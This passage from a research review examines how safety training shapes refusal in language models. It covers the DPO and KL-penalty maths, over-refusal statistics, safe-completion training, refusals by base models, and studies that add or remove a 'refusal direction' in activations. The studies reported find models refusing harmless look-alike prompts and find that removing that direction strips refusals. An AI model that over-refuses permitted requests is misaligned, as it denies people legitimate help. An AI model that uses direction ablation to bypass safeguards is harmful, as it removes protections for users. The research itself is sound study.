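The way developers collect refusals may thin out the data near the boundary. In one common method, developers tell the model to refuse a harmful prompt, keep the response if a classifier accepts it as a refusal, and discard the prompt otherwise. When *Safety for Whom?* used this method on political prompts, one attempt per prompt failed on 8,009 of them, or 19.88%. The model answered these prompts despite the instruction, so they are probably among the ones it treats as least clearly harmful, and discarding them may remove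 mostly borderline prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number of failures to 79.

### What the training objective predicts

Preference training with a drift penalty looks for the policy π (the model's distribution over whole answers) that earns the most reward without moving too far from a reference model. As Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, write the objective, for a single prompt x it is

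F(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β · ln(π* / π_ref) + β · ln Z, and put that into the objective. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

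F(π) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy scores higher.

If we again divide the answers into refusals and compliant answers, and every refusal earns Δ more reward than every compliant answer, the formula multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(Δ / β). With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.25, the factor is exp(4), or about 54.6. The table applies this factor to prompts that the reference model refuses at different rates.

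| Reference model refuses | Trained model refuses | KL(trained‖reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 74% | 1.66 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.58 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.10 |

The divergence peaks at about 1.67 nats, on prompts that the reference model refuses 6% of the time and the trained model 77% of the time. Those prompts are near the trained model's refusal boundary. The divergence in the other direction, KL(reference‖trained), peaks at the same height, but on prompts that the reference model refuses 23% of the time. The reward gap is the same in every row, and the number of training pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so a peak near the boundary can arise without any concentration of data there. Finding one would therefore not by itself support the boundary-data explanation.

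The reward gap would not be constant in practice, because annotators favour answering mild prompts. If the reference model refuses a harmless look-alike prompt 10% of the time and the gap is −1, in favour of answering, refusal falls to 0.2%. The divergence is only 0.10 nats, because the reference model already answered 90% of the time. For a reward gap of the same size, teaching a model to refuse a borderline prompt therefore moves it much further from its reference than teaching it to answer the harmless look-alike.

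The amount of data still matters, because a reward model has to learn r from examples. Suppose that, on a scale of explicitness from 1 to 10, annotators prefer answers at levels 1 and 2 and refusals at levels 8 to 10, and there are no examples in between. A reward model can then switch from preferring answers to preferring refusals anywhere from level 3 to level 8 and fit the data equally well. Examples at levels 3 to 7 would determine where the switch belongs. They would raise divergence on prompts that the model would otherwise have wrongly answered and lower it on prompts that it would have wrongly refused. More data near the boundary would make the result more accurate but would not generally increase the divergence.

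Real training may not reach the ideal described by the formula. The table gives distances from the reference model, and distances from the pretrained base model could follow a different pattern.

### Which pairs pull hardest

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses the optimum formula in reverse and treats the change in an answer's log-probability as the answer's reward. For a pair with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the scaled margin is

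m = β · [ ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

and the loss for that pair is

L = −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The margin measures how much more training has raised the chosen answer than the rejected one. Differentiating the loss shows how strongly each pair pulls on the model:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π(y_l|x) ]

The weight σ(−m) is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.018 at m = 4. Once training has pushed a pair's answers well apart, the pair has almost no further effect, while pairs it has barely separated keep nearly their full weight. If borderline pairs are harder to separate, training should increasingly concentrate on them.

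The margin m measures only change from the reference model. Before the first update the two models are identical, so m is 0 for every pair, borderline or overt, even if the reference model already gave the chosen answer a far higher probability than the rejected one.

The emphasis can become large later in training, even if few of the pairs are near the boundary. Suppose 5% of the pairs are borderline, and after some training they have a margin of 0.5 while the overt pairs have reached 4. A borderline pair then has a weight of 0.38, about 21 times the weight of an overt one. The borderline pairs' share of the total weight has risen from 5% at the start to 52%.

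However, a large weight does not mean a large net movement, because pairs can pull in opposite directions. If a share q of annotators prefer refusing a certain prompt and the rest prefer answering it, the average pull towards refusal is

q · σ(−m) − (1 − q) · σ(m) = q − σ(m)

with m now the margin of refusing over answering. Training stops moving the prompt when σ(m) equals q. If annotators split evenly, m stays at 0 forever, with every pair at half weight and all of it cancelling out. If 73% prefer refusing, m settles at 1, the reward gap used in the table. If everyone agrees, the pull never reaches zero and the margin grows until training ends. Annotators presumably agree most on overt requests, so this method may change the log-odds of refusal more there than at the boundary, which is the opposite of what the boundary-data explanation needs.

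These formulas treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one changes its answers to others. *Direct Preference Optimization* lists generalisation beyond the training data among its open questions. Only experiments can show how far refusal spreads from the training prompts.

### Training on requests to refuse

In an early experiment of this kind, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 everyday instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety prompts came from a random sample of Anthropic's red-team questions, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, which were mostly refusals.

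The 7B LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the training mix, made responses much less harmful without hurting general ability. With 2,000 examples, the model also gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as where to shoot a photo. Fifty prompts give only a rough rate, and these models are old, but the direction of the effect has held up.

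*Safety for Whom?* found over-refusal in a newer model with far more data. Training Qwen3-8B only on refusals to manipulative political requests raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe responses on three general tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Refusals on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest rose from 2% (5 prompts) to 74% (185 prompts). Most of these prompts have nothing to do with politics, so the training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in subjects the refusal data didn't cover.

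In both results, the training sets contained no examples that showed the model which look-alike prompts to answer, yet the model still changed a great deal on those prompts. A large change near the boundary therefore does not require a concentration of contrasting examples there. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the lack of such examples caused the over-refusal, and their proposed remedy amounts to adding boundary data to make the change smaller.

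In Qwen3-8B, refusal rose by similar amounts on look-alike and overt prompts (72 and 75 percentage points, respectively), so the experiments don't show a larger change on look-alike prompts. The model had already been post-trained, so these figures measure only what further training added.

### Adding the harmless side

*Safety for Whom?* also tested the remedy, using its pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on more than 32,000 refusals, one with 4,986 of the harmless prompts added and one without them, and tested both on 1,539 new pairs.

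| Test prompts | Refused without boundary data | Refused with boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side (should answer) | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful side (should refuse) | 91.88% | 87.72% |

Adding the boundary data cut wrongful refusals from 507 prompts to 64 and correct refusals from 1,414 to 1,350. The added examples taught the model to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, beyond making it less inclined to refuse in general. The log-odds of refusal fell by 2.43 on harmless prompts, and the same drop on harmful prompts would have left the model refusing only half of them.

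This experiment is the closest one here to a test of the explanation, because it varies the data near the boundary and measures behaviour there. The result goes against the simple version, because adding boundary data moved the model back towards answering, as the starting model usually did. The loss function makes this outcome likely, since it trains on refusals in the ordinary way but penalises divergence from the starting model on harmless prompts. Doubling the number of harmless prompts would double the pressure to stay close to the starting model.

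The experiment added only the harmless half of the pairs. Adding borderline prompts with refusals might well increase the divergence, as the optimum formula predicts for prompts that the model had mostly answered. The researchers also did not measure next-token distributions, and they worked on one topic and mainly with one model. They trained the version with boundary data on more examples in total, so some of the improvement could come from extra harmless data of any kind.

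Another comparison in the same study used nearly the same harmless prompts from an outside dataset but varied the answers. One training mix used the dataset's answers, and the other used the model's own, after a classifier had confirmed that they were not refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.20% with the dataset's answers and 5.20% with the model's own. With a different set of refusals in the mix, the figures were 25.20% and 4.40%. The prompts' position relative to the boundary hardly changed, so it can't explain differences this large. The source of the answers and the checking changed together, so either could be responsible.

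### Refusals as rejected answers

Haldar and colleagues compared two kinds of dataset that handle harmful prompts identically, with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer. They differ on safe prompts. In the *preference* data, both responses answer the question and one is better. In the *compliance-refusal* data, the rejected response is a fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on each dataset with four methods and measured how often it gave an undesired response to harmful requests. (KTO, BCO and KLDO are relatives of DPO that label single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.)

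| Method | Preference data | Compliance-refusal data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| KTO | 32.1% | 13.3% |
| BCO | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| KLDO | 22.1% | 10.8% |

The compliance-refusal data did better with every method, cutting the rate by 30% to 59%. So changing only the rejected response to safe prompts also changed how the model treated harmful prompts.

Haldar and colleagues' theory explains part of this. For BCO and KLDO, they show that the best policy has the form

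π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · R(x, y)^(1/β)

where R is the probability of the answer among the chosen responses divided by its probability among the rejected ones. As in the reward formula, the number of examples is absent. If refusals to safe prompts appear only among the rejected responses, R is zero and training removes them. In the preference data they appear in neither group, so R is zero divided by zero, and nothing in the data determines whether the model should refuse a safe prompt.

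The preference-trained models did not refuse everything, even though the fixed sentence is always preferred when it appears in such data. A model that refused everything would do very well on harmful requests, and these models did worse than that. Haldar and colleagues argue that contrast on both sides separates harmful from safe prompts more sharply inside the network. Their measure of that separation rose with all four methods, by 15% for DPO and 133% for BCO.

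These results are compatible with the boundary-data explanation but don't test it. The safe prompts are everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection, and most are probably far from any refusal boundary. The gain came from showing the model both when to refuse and when not to, without any particular effort to use difficult cases. The study has the advantage of starting from a pretrained base model, but it doesn't report that model's rate of undesired responses (the model tended to repeat the prompt) or compare over-refusal under the two datasets.

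### Refusals without prompts

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on assistant replies alone, without the instructions that produced them. Models trained with this method, called response tuning, answered a wide range of new instructions, and human raters judged 75% to 91% of the answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B excellent.

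An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data into 1,000 ordinary replies. They trained some models on the replies alone, which is called response tuning, and others on the same replies with their prompts. The response-tuned models needed more refusals to reach a given refusal rate on harmful requests, but with enough of them they came close to the models trained with prompts. Both kinds of model refused safe XSTest prompts at similar rates.

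The dataset has no prompts, so the model's selective refusals can't come from training on prompts near the boundary. They come partly from the replies. A typical refusal in this data names the request, for instance by saying that the assistant can't give information about breaking into someone's house. A base model that has learned to write such sentences can infer what kind of question would precede them. The rest of the selectivity presumably comes from pretraining, where the model learned which replies fit which questions.

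This is a stronger test than Haldar and colleagues' comparison of datasets because it removes the supposed cause and still finds much of the effect. It shows that a model can acquire selective refusal without paired examples, but not whether divergence from the base model still peaks near the boundary, since An and colleagues measured refusal rates on harmful and look-alike prompts without grading the prompts. A weaker version of the explanation could also still be true, in which paired data add a peak to a pattern that exists without them.

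An and colleagues then prompted untuned base models with sample replies, including one refusal, but left out the instructions those replies answered. GPT-4 rated the models' answers, including their safety, about as highly as when the prompt included the instructions. Because the examples didn't change the weights, the base model's own knowledge must determine which requests it refuses.

### Rewarding safe content

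The experiments above changed the training examples but kept refusal as the correct response to harmful prompts, whereas *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* changes which response counts as correct. It starts from a weakness of training a model to either answer or refuse. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same electrical calculations for setting off fireworks from a distance. It gave full figures when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the request opened by asking how to light them. o3 was therefore responding to the apparent intent of each request.

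In safe-completion training, the supervised examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets nothing however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little, because it doesn't help. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so a good refusal can still earn a high reward.

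The optimum formula shows what this does to a dual-use prompt. The starting probabilities and rewards below are invented, and β is again 0.25.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 10% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Partial, safe answer | 10% | 0.6 | 54% |
| Full, unsafe answer | 80% | 0 | 39% |

The KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 0.60 nats, but only 0.005 nats of that comes from the change in how often the model refuses. The trained model refuses slightly less often, and nearly all of the change is in the kind of answer it gives. Counting refusals would not detect this change, just as it does not detect steering.

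OpenAI tested the approach by training one model to refuse and another to give safe completions. The two had the same architecture, pretraining data and non-safety post-training data, and the same amount of safety training. Automated graders found the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. It was also more helpful when its answers were safe, especially on malicious prompts, where it scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time.

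This comparison changed the target of safety training while keeping its quantity nearly fixed. Behaviour on dual-use prompts still changed, so the amount of training alone doesn't determine that behaviour. But the supervised examples changed along with the reward. The experiment also didn't vary how many prompts lay near the boundary, so it can't show whether more dual-use prompts would have changed either model further. OpenAI didn't compare either model's predictions with a base model's.

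OpenAI used this training in its GPT-5 models. Other developers may keep the refusal boundary where it is and improve only the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this by making refusals more explanatory and constructive. This would increase the divergence between the two models in how they refuse, without changing the divergence in whether they refuse or comply.

### Moving the data

One could test the explanation directly by training several aligned models from the same base model and varying only where the training prompts fall in series graded by explicitness. Each training set would have the same number of pairs, the same balance of preferred refusals and preferred answers, and the same rule for choosing the preferred response. The first set would cover all levels of explicitness evenly. The second would concentrate on the levels where the model trained on the first set sometimes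 refuses and sometimes answers, the third would leave those levels out, and the fourth would concentrate on mild prompts well below them.

If the density of the data causes the peak, the peak should be tallest in the model trained on boundary prompts and nearly absent in the model that saw none. It should shift towards mild prompts in the model trained mostly on those. If the base model's refusal rates and the reward gap cause the peak, all the models should diverge most on roughly the same prompts, and those with little boundary data would differ mainly in how accurately they separate neighbouring prompts. Repeating the experiment with a base model pretrained on data without safety filtering would help rule out filtering as the cause of the peak.

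The researchers would also need to save checkpoints during training. The DPO loss weights all pairs equally at the start and later gives more weight to pairs the model separates poorly, so a peak that grows only late in training, and only where annotators agree, would suggest that this weighting is the cause. A peak that appears within the first few updates, when the data is evenly spread, would have to come from something the base model already does.

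## Base models that already refuse, and where refusal sits in the network

Some base models refuse about half of harmful requests, so post-training may not have to teach refusal from scratch. It might make an existing behavior more frequent, or it might build a new mechanism that produces similar refusals. Refusal rates can't distinguish these possibilities, because either would raise them. Researchers have therefore transferred parts of the internal activity, or some of the layers, between base and post-trained models to see what changes.

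### Refusal before post-training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, the last of which was paired with its chat descendant Vicuna 7B. Each model answered by greedy decoding. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry", and the researchers also checked responses by hand. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not declining questions in general.

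The prompt format matters a great deal here. Kissane and colleagues gave Qwen's base model the same chat template as the chat version, because the base model worked with it. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense with its template, so they changed the label for the model's turn from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels. All three base models were continuing a conversation in which an assistant speaks next, and a character with that name plausibly refuses to help with a crime. One commenter on the post pointed out that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a character called "henchman".

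In a test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and all of them when Vicuna's system prompt was added in front. That system prompt describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention harm or refusal. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a different prompt could remove most of the divergence between the base and aligned models that comes from whether they refuse or comply.

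Base refusals can also differ in kind. LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, while Vicuna's included long moral explanations. Many of Pythia's refusals under the longer prompt were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. A phrase count does not distinguish "I'm sorry, I don't know how" from "I'm sorry, that would be wrong". The next-token distributions may even agree for the first few words, before the two replies diverge.

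### Chat data in pretraining

Several commenters objected that the newer models in the study may not be base models in the usual sense. According to the Qwen 2 technical report, the developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data and mixed in instruction data. The commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unwanted or unsafe text, and one commenter suggested that removing harmful completions makes refusal a more likely continuation. Web text written after ChatGPT's release also contains ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues accepted that such data could make the distinction between base and chat models less clear.

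Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made from web pages that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful. A generative model turns each page into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant briefly explains why the request is inappropriate. A model pretrained on these dialogues would have learned an assistant's refusals before post-training began. As with filtered pretraining data, comparing this model with its aligned version would therefore miss part of the effect of safety training.

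LLaMA 1 is the main evidence against the objection. It refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web data date from before November 2022 and ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. The commenter who had blamed filtering withdrew the argument after considering this case. Pythia's 13% refusal rate is further evidence, since its training text dates from 2020. A model could learn from refusals in ordinary writing to answer harmful requests with refusals.

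The reply shows that a model can refuse without having read ChatGPT's answers, but chat data may still matter in newer models, whose refusals sounded much more like a chat model's. Not every newer base model refuses often. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests in a later test with "User" and "Assistant" labels, slightly below the roughly 24% that would produce a peak at the boundary in the earlier two-outcome example.

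### The refusal direction

At each layer, a transformer represents every token position by a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these numbers in 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and averaged the activations at positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The difference between the averages is

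r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They calculated r at every layer and every such position, then used separate prompts to choose the vector that influenced refusal most cleanly as the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether r affects refusal by changing the activations and observing the replies. The existence of r is little evidence by itself, since any two groups of prompts have different average activations. Adding r to the activations on harmless instructions made the models begin to refuse them. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Setting the component of the activations along r to zero made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Both changes act only along r, so r has a causal influence on refusal.

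The result is weaker evidence of what the direction represents. A chat model refuses nearly all of the harmful instructions and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both subject and coming reply, and the vector r may reflect both differences. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction expressed in base models given the instructions without a chat template. In Frank's terms, this is evidence of detection in the base model. Showing that the base model uses the same direction to refuse would take a further experiment.

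### Carrying the direction from one model to another

Kissane and colleagues ran that experiment. They calculated a refusal direction for each base and chat model from 32 pairs of instructions, then applied both directions to the base model. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, adding either direction raised the base model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but also made it refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. They concluded that in these two families, post-training reinforces a mechanism the base model already has.

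LLaMA 1 differed from the other families. Adding a direction still produced refusals, though the base model's own direction often produced incompetent ones, and removing that direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removing a direction stopped refusals only when the direction came from Vicuna itself. LLaMA 1 is the model least likely to have been trained on chat data, so such data may give newer base models a chat-like mechanism. But LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable, which could explain the difference too, and three families are too few to separate these explanations.

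Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the base model's refusal direction was largely unrelated to those of two aligned models, with very low cosine similarity. They also applied the base model's direction to aligned models and compared its effect with that of each model's own direction. One of the four aligned models is the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3, which comes from the same base model as Meta's Llama Instruct.

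| Change to the activations | Aligned model | Refused, no change | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| | Gemma 2 9B instruct | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Added, harmless requests | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
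| | Gemma 2 9B instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| | Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This fits Llama Instruct and Gemma well but is too strong for Qwen and Tulu 3 SFT. In Qwen, removing the base model's direction reduced refusals almost nine-tenths as much as removing the chat model's own direction. In Tulu 3 SFT, adding the base model's direction made the model refuse most harmless requests.

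They found a different pattern for truthfulness. In each model, they calculated a direction that separates true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. The base and aligned models' directions were very similar. A classifier built on the base model's direction sorted Llama Instruct's activations about as accurately as one built on Llama Instruct's own direction, with differences of less than four percentage points on six sets of statements. The base direction was also about as effective as the aligned model's own at flipping that model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Post-training evidently can leave an internal direction largely unchanged, which makes the change in refusal more notable.

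### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models explains little of the difference in results, because both studies include Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. They also use nearly identical prompts for these base models and score refusals by stock phrases. But Kissane and colleagues mainly moved the chat model's refusal direction into the base model, whereas Du and colleagues moved the base model's refusal direction into the aligned model. Both results can be true of the same pair of models, as an invented example with only two activation values shows. The first value marks a harmful subject, and the second marks the start of a refusal.

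Suppose the base model's direction is (2, 0) and the aligned model's is (1, 3). In the base model, each unit of either value adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal. In the aligned model, the first value has no effect at this layer, because the model has already used the subject to set the second value. Each unit of the second value adds 4. Adding each direction then changes the log-odds as follows.

| Direction added | In the base model | In the aligned model |
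|---|---|---|
| Base (2, 0) | 2·1 + 0·1 = 2 | 2·0 + 0·4 = 0 |
| Aligned (1, 3) | 1·1 + 3·1 = 4 | 1·0 + 3·4 = 12 |

The refusal directions in the base and aligned models have a cosine similarity of only 0.32. The aligned model's direction works better in the base model than the base model's own, but the base model's direction has no effect in the aligned model. A base model that can respond to a refusal signal doesn't necessarily produce the same signal.

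The measure also has a problem in this example, because the two vectors could have a low similarity even if the internal signal for refusing had not changed. Llama 3.1's base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ mostly in subject and seldom in whether the model is about to refuse. The Instruct model refused 98%, so its activations on the two sets nearly always differ in both. Comparing harmful requests that the base model refuses with similar ones it answers would isolate refusal better, and prompts near its refusal boundary would include both kinds.

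Removing the base vector from Llama's base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, which is direct evidence that the vector was a poor measure of refusal even in the model it came from. Its failure to reduce refusal in Llama Instruct therefore doesn't show that post-training moved the refusal mechanism.

Differences in prompt format may explain part of the contrast between a stable truth direction and a changed refusal direction. For refusal, the aligned models received their official chat templates and the base models received substitutes. In Llama, the chosen vectors also came from different positions in the prompt (the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last in Instruct). For truthfulness, both kinds of model apparently received the same plain statements. Prompt format can't explain the whole contrast, because Gemma's two templates differed only slightly, both vectors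 came from the last position, and the transfer still failed.

The Tulu 3 result is also harder to interpret than Du and colleagues suggest. Meta did not train Llama Instruct from the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, so the two models differ in all of their post-training data. Du and colleagues propose that the base direction triggered refusals in the SFT model and not in Instruct because DPO made Instruct less inclined to refuse. The later Tulu 3 checkpoints would give a cleaner test of this explanation.

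### Swapping the layers of two models

Moving a single vector tests one hypothesis about how a model refuses. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) instead combined the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other. This method doesn't assume where refusal lies in the network, and it measures next-token scores directly.

The example below uses the borderline question about opening a lock without its key, with invented numbers. It assumes that the base model's most likely next token is "You", which starts an answer, and the aligned model's is "I", which starts a refusal. The procedure has five steps.

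1. Give both models the same plain text and let them generate by greedy decoding until their top tokens differ. All the text before that point is shared.
2. Choose a cut in the network, which for Llama 3.1 8B comes after 19 of the 32 layers.
3. Run the text through the base model's first 19 layers, and pass the activations at every position to the aligned model's last 13.
4. Subtract the logit of "You" from the logit of "I" in the output.
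5. Repeat this for the other three combinations of early and late layers.

| | Base late layers | Aligned late layers | Effect of changing the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | −2.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Aligned early layers | −0.9 | +1.5 | +2.4 |

The aligned model's late layers raise the refusal token by an extra 0.8 logits when they run on the base model's early layers, and by an extra 2.4 when they run on their own. Zhou calls the difference, here 1.6, the upstream-dependence interaction. If it is near zero, the post-training changes to the late layers work equally well on the base model's early activations. A positive value means that the late layers depend on changes that post-training made earlier in the network.

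The example also shows why the late layers' share of a change may have no single value. The whole change from base to aligned is 3.5 logits. The late layers account for 0.8 of it if one replaces them first, and for 2.4 if one replaces the early layers first.

Zhou tested five model families on about 600 prompts each. The interaction was 1.25 logits for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.30 for Qwen2.5 32B, 1.46 for Qwen3 4B, 1.85 for OLMo 2 7B and 2.53 for Mistral 7B. On average, replacing the late layers moved the score by 0.76 logits after the base model's early layers and by 2.44 after the aligned model's. The first shift roughly doubled the odds of the aligned model's token relative to the base model's token, and the second multiplied them by more than eleven. The interaction stayed positive at every cut point Zhou tested, from 40% of the way through the network to just before the last layer.

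A hybrid of two networks could also perform badly just because its halves never trained together, but some of the other tests suggest that this isn't the full explanation. OpenMath2 is a mathematics model trained from Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics problems, its late layers raised its preferred token by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own, so a large learned change can work on the base model's activations. Models further pretrained on code or biomedical text also showed almost no interaction on general prompts, although they may have drifted less from the base.

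Zhou's 600 test prompts include 75 harmful requests and 75 safety prompts that a model should answer, but Zhou gives no separate result for these sensitive prompts. The overall mean of 1.68 could hide an exception, since an interaction of zero on all the harmful requests and an average of 1.92 on the other 525 prompts would give the same mean. The procedure also stops at the first disagreement, so it may often catch a difference in style before either model has begun to answer or refuse.

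Two of the results still bear on refusal indirectly. Tulu 3's interaction on a larger set of prompts was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final model, compared with 1.57 for Meta's Instruct. The SFT checkpoint, whose late layers relied least on new early processing, is also the one in which the base model's refusal direction still triggered refusals. That would make sense if its early layers still produced activations similar to the base model's. But the evidence for this link comes from two aligned models, and most of the prompts used to measure the interaction were unrelated to safety.

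In the other result, Zhou trained pairs of models on identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair received an ordinary instruction naming the format, and the other received a made-up code word. The interaction was higher with the code words, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already evokes the right format in the base model, while the early layers have to learn what a new code means. The base models' refusals suggest that a harmful request is already a familiar cue for refusal. If so, post-training should need less new processing in the early layers for refusals than for an unfamiliar rule. Separate figures for the 75 harmful requests would help test this, and repeating the swap on prompts that grow gradually more explicit would show whether the dependence changes near the refusal boundary.

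### One base model, three kinds of training

Released models differ in both their data and their training methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the method by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that raises the odds of a chosen answer over a rejected one without a reference model.

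They tested the results on 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. They used a safety classifier to judge the answers to the harmful prompts and a list of stock phrases to identify refusals of the harmless ones.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none (base) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
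| | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none (base) | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | none (base) | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The base models' low refusal rates on look-alikes need some caution, because the phrase list may miss refusals in other words, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The rise after SFT is nevertheless large, at 36 to 54 percentage points. Adding reasoning to the answers reduced it to less than one point in Gemma, even though the two SFT versions share their training prompts. The target answers therefore matter as well as the prompts, as in *Safety for Whom?*. (Phrase matching may also treat an answer that opens with reasoning differently.)

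The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than the paper implies when it describes the training data as fixed. Both SFT versions used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO requires a rejected answer for each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained the ORPO version on 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety collection. Its low rate of harmful answers could come from the much higher share of safety data as well as from the method.

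All three kinds of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings. In all three model families, the directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. The refusal direction after post-training therefore depends on the training method.

To find the layers that influence refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from a matched harmless prompt, and measured

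effect = [ D(patched) − D(harmful) ] / [ D(harmless) − D(harmful) ]

where D is the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the harmless prompt's prediction. In every version of every model, the effect was largest in the late layers.

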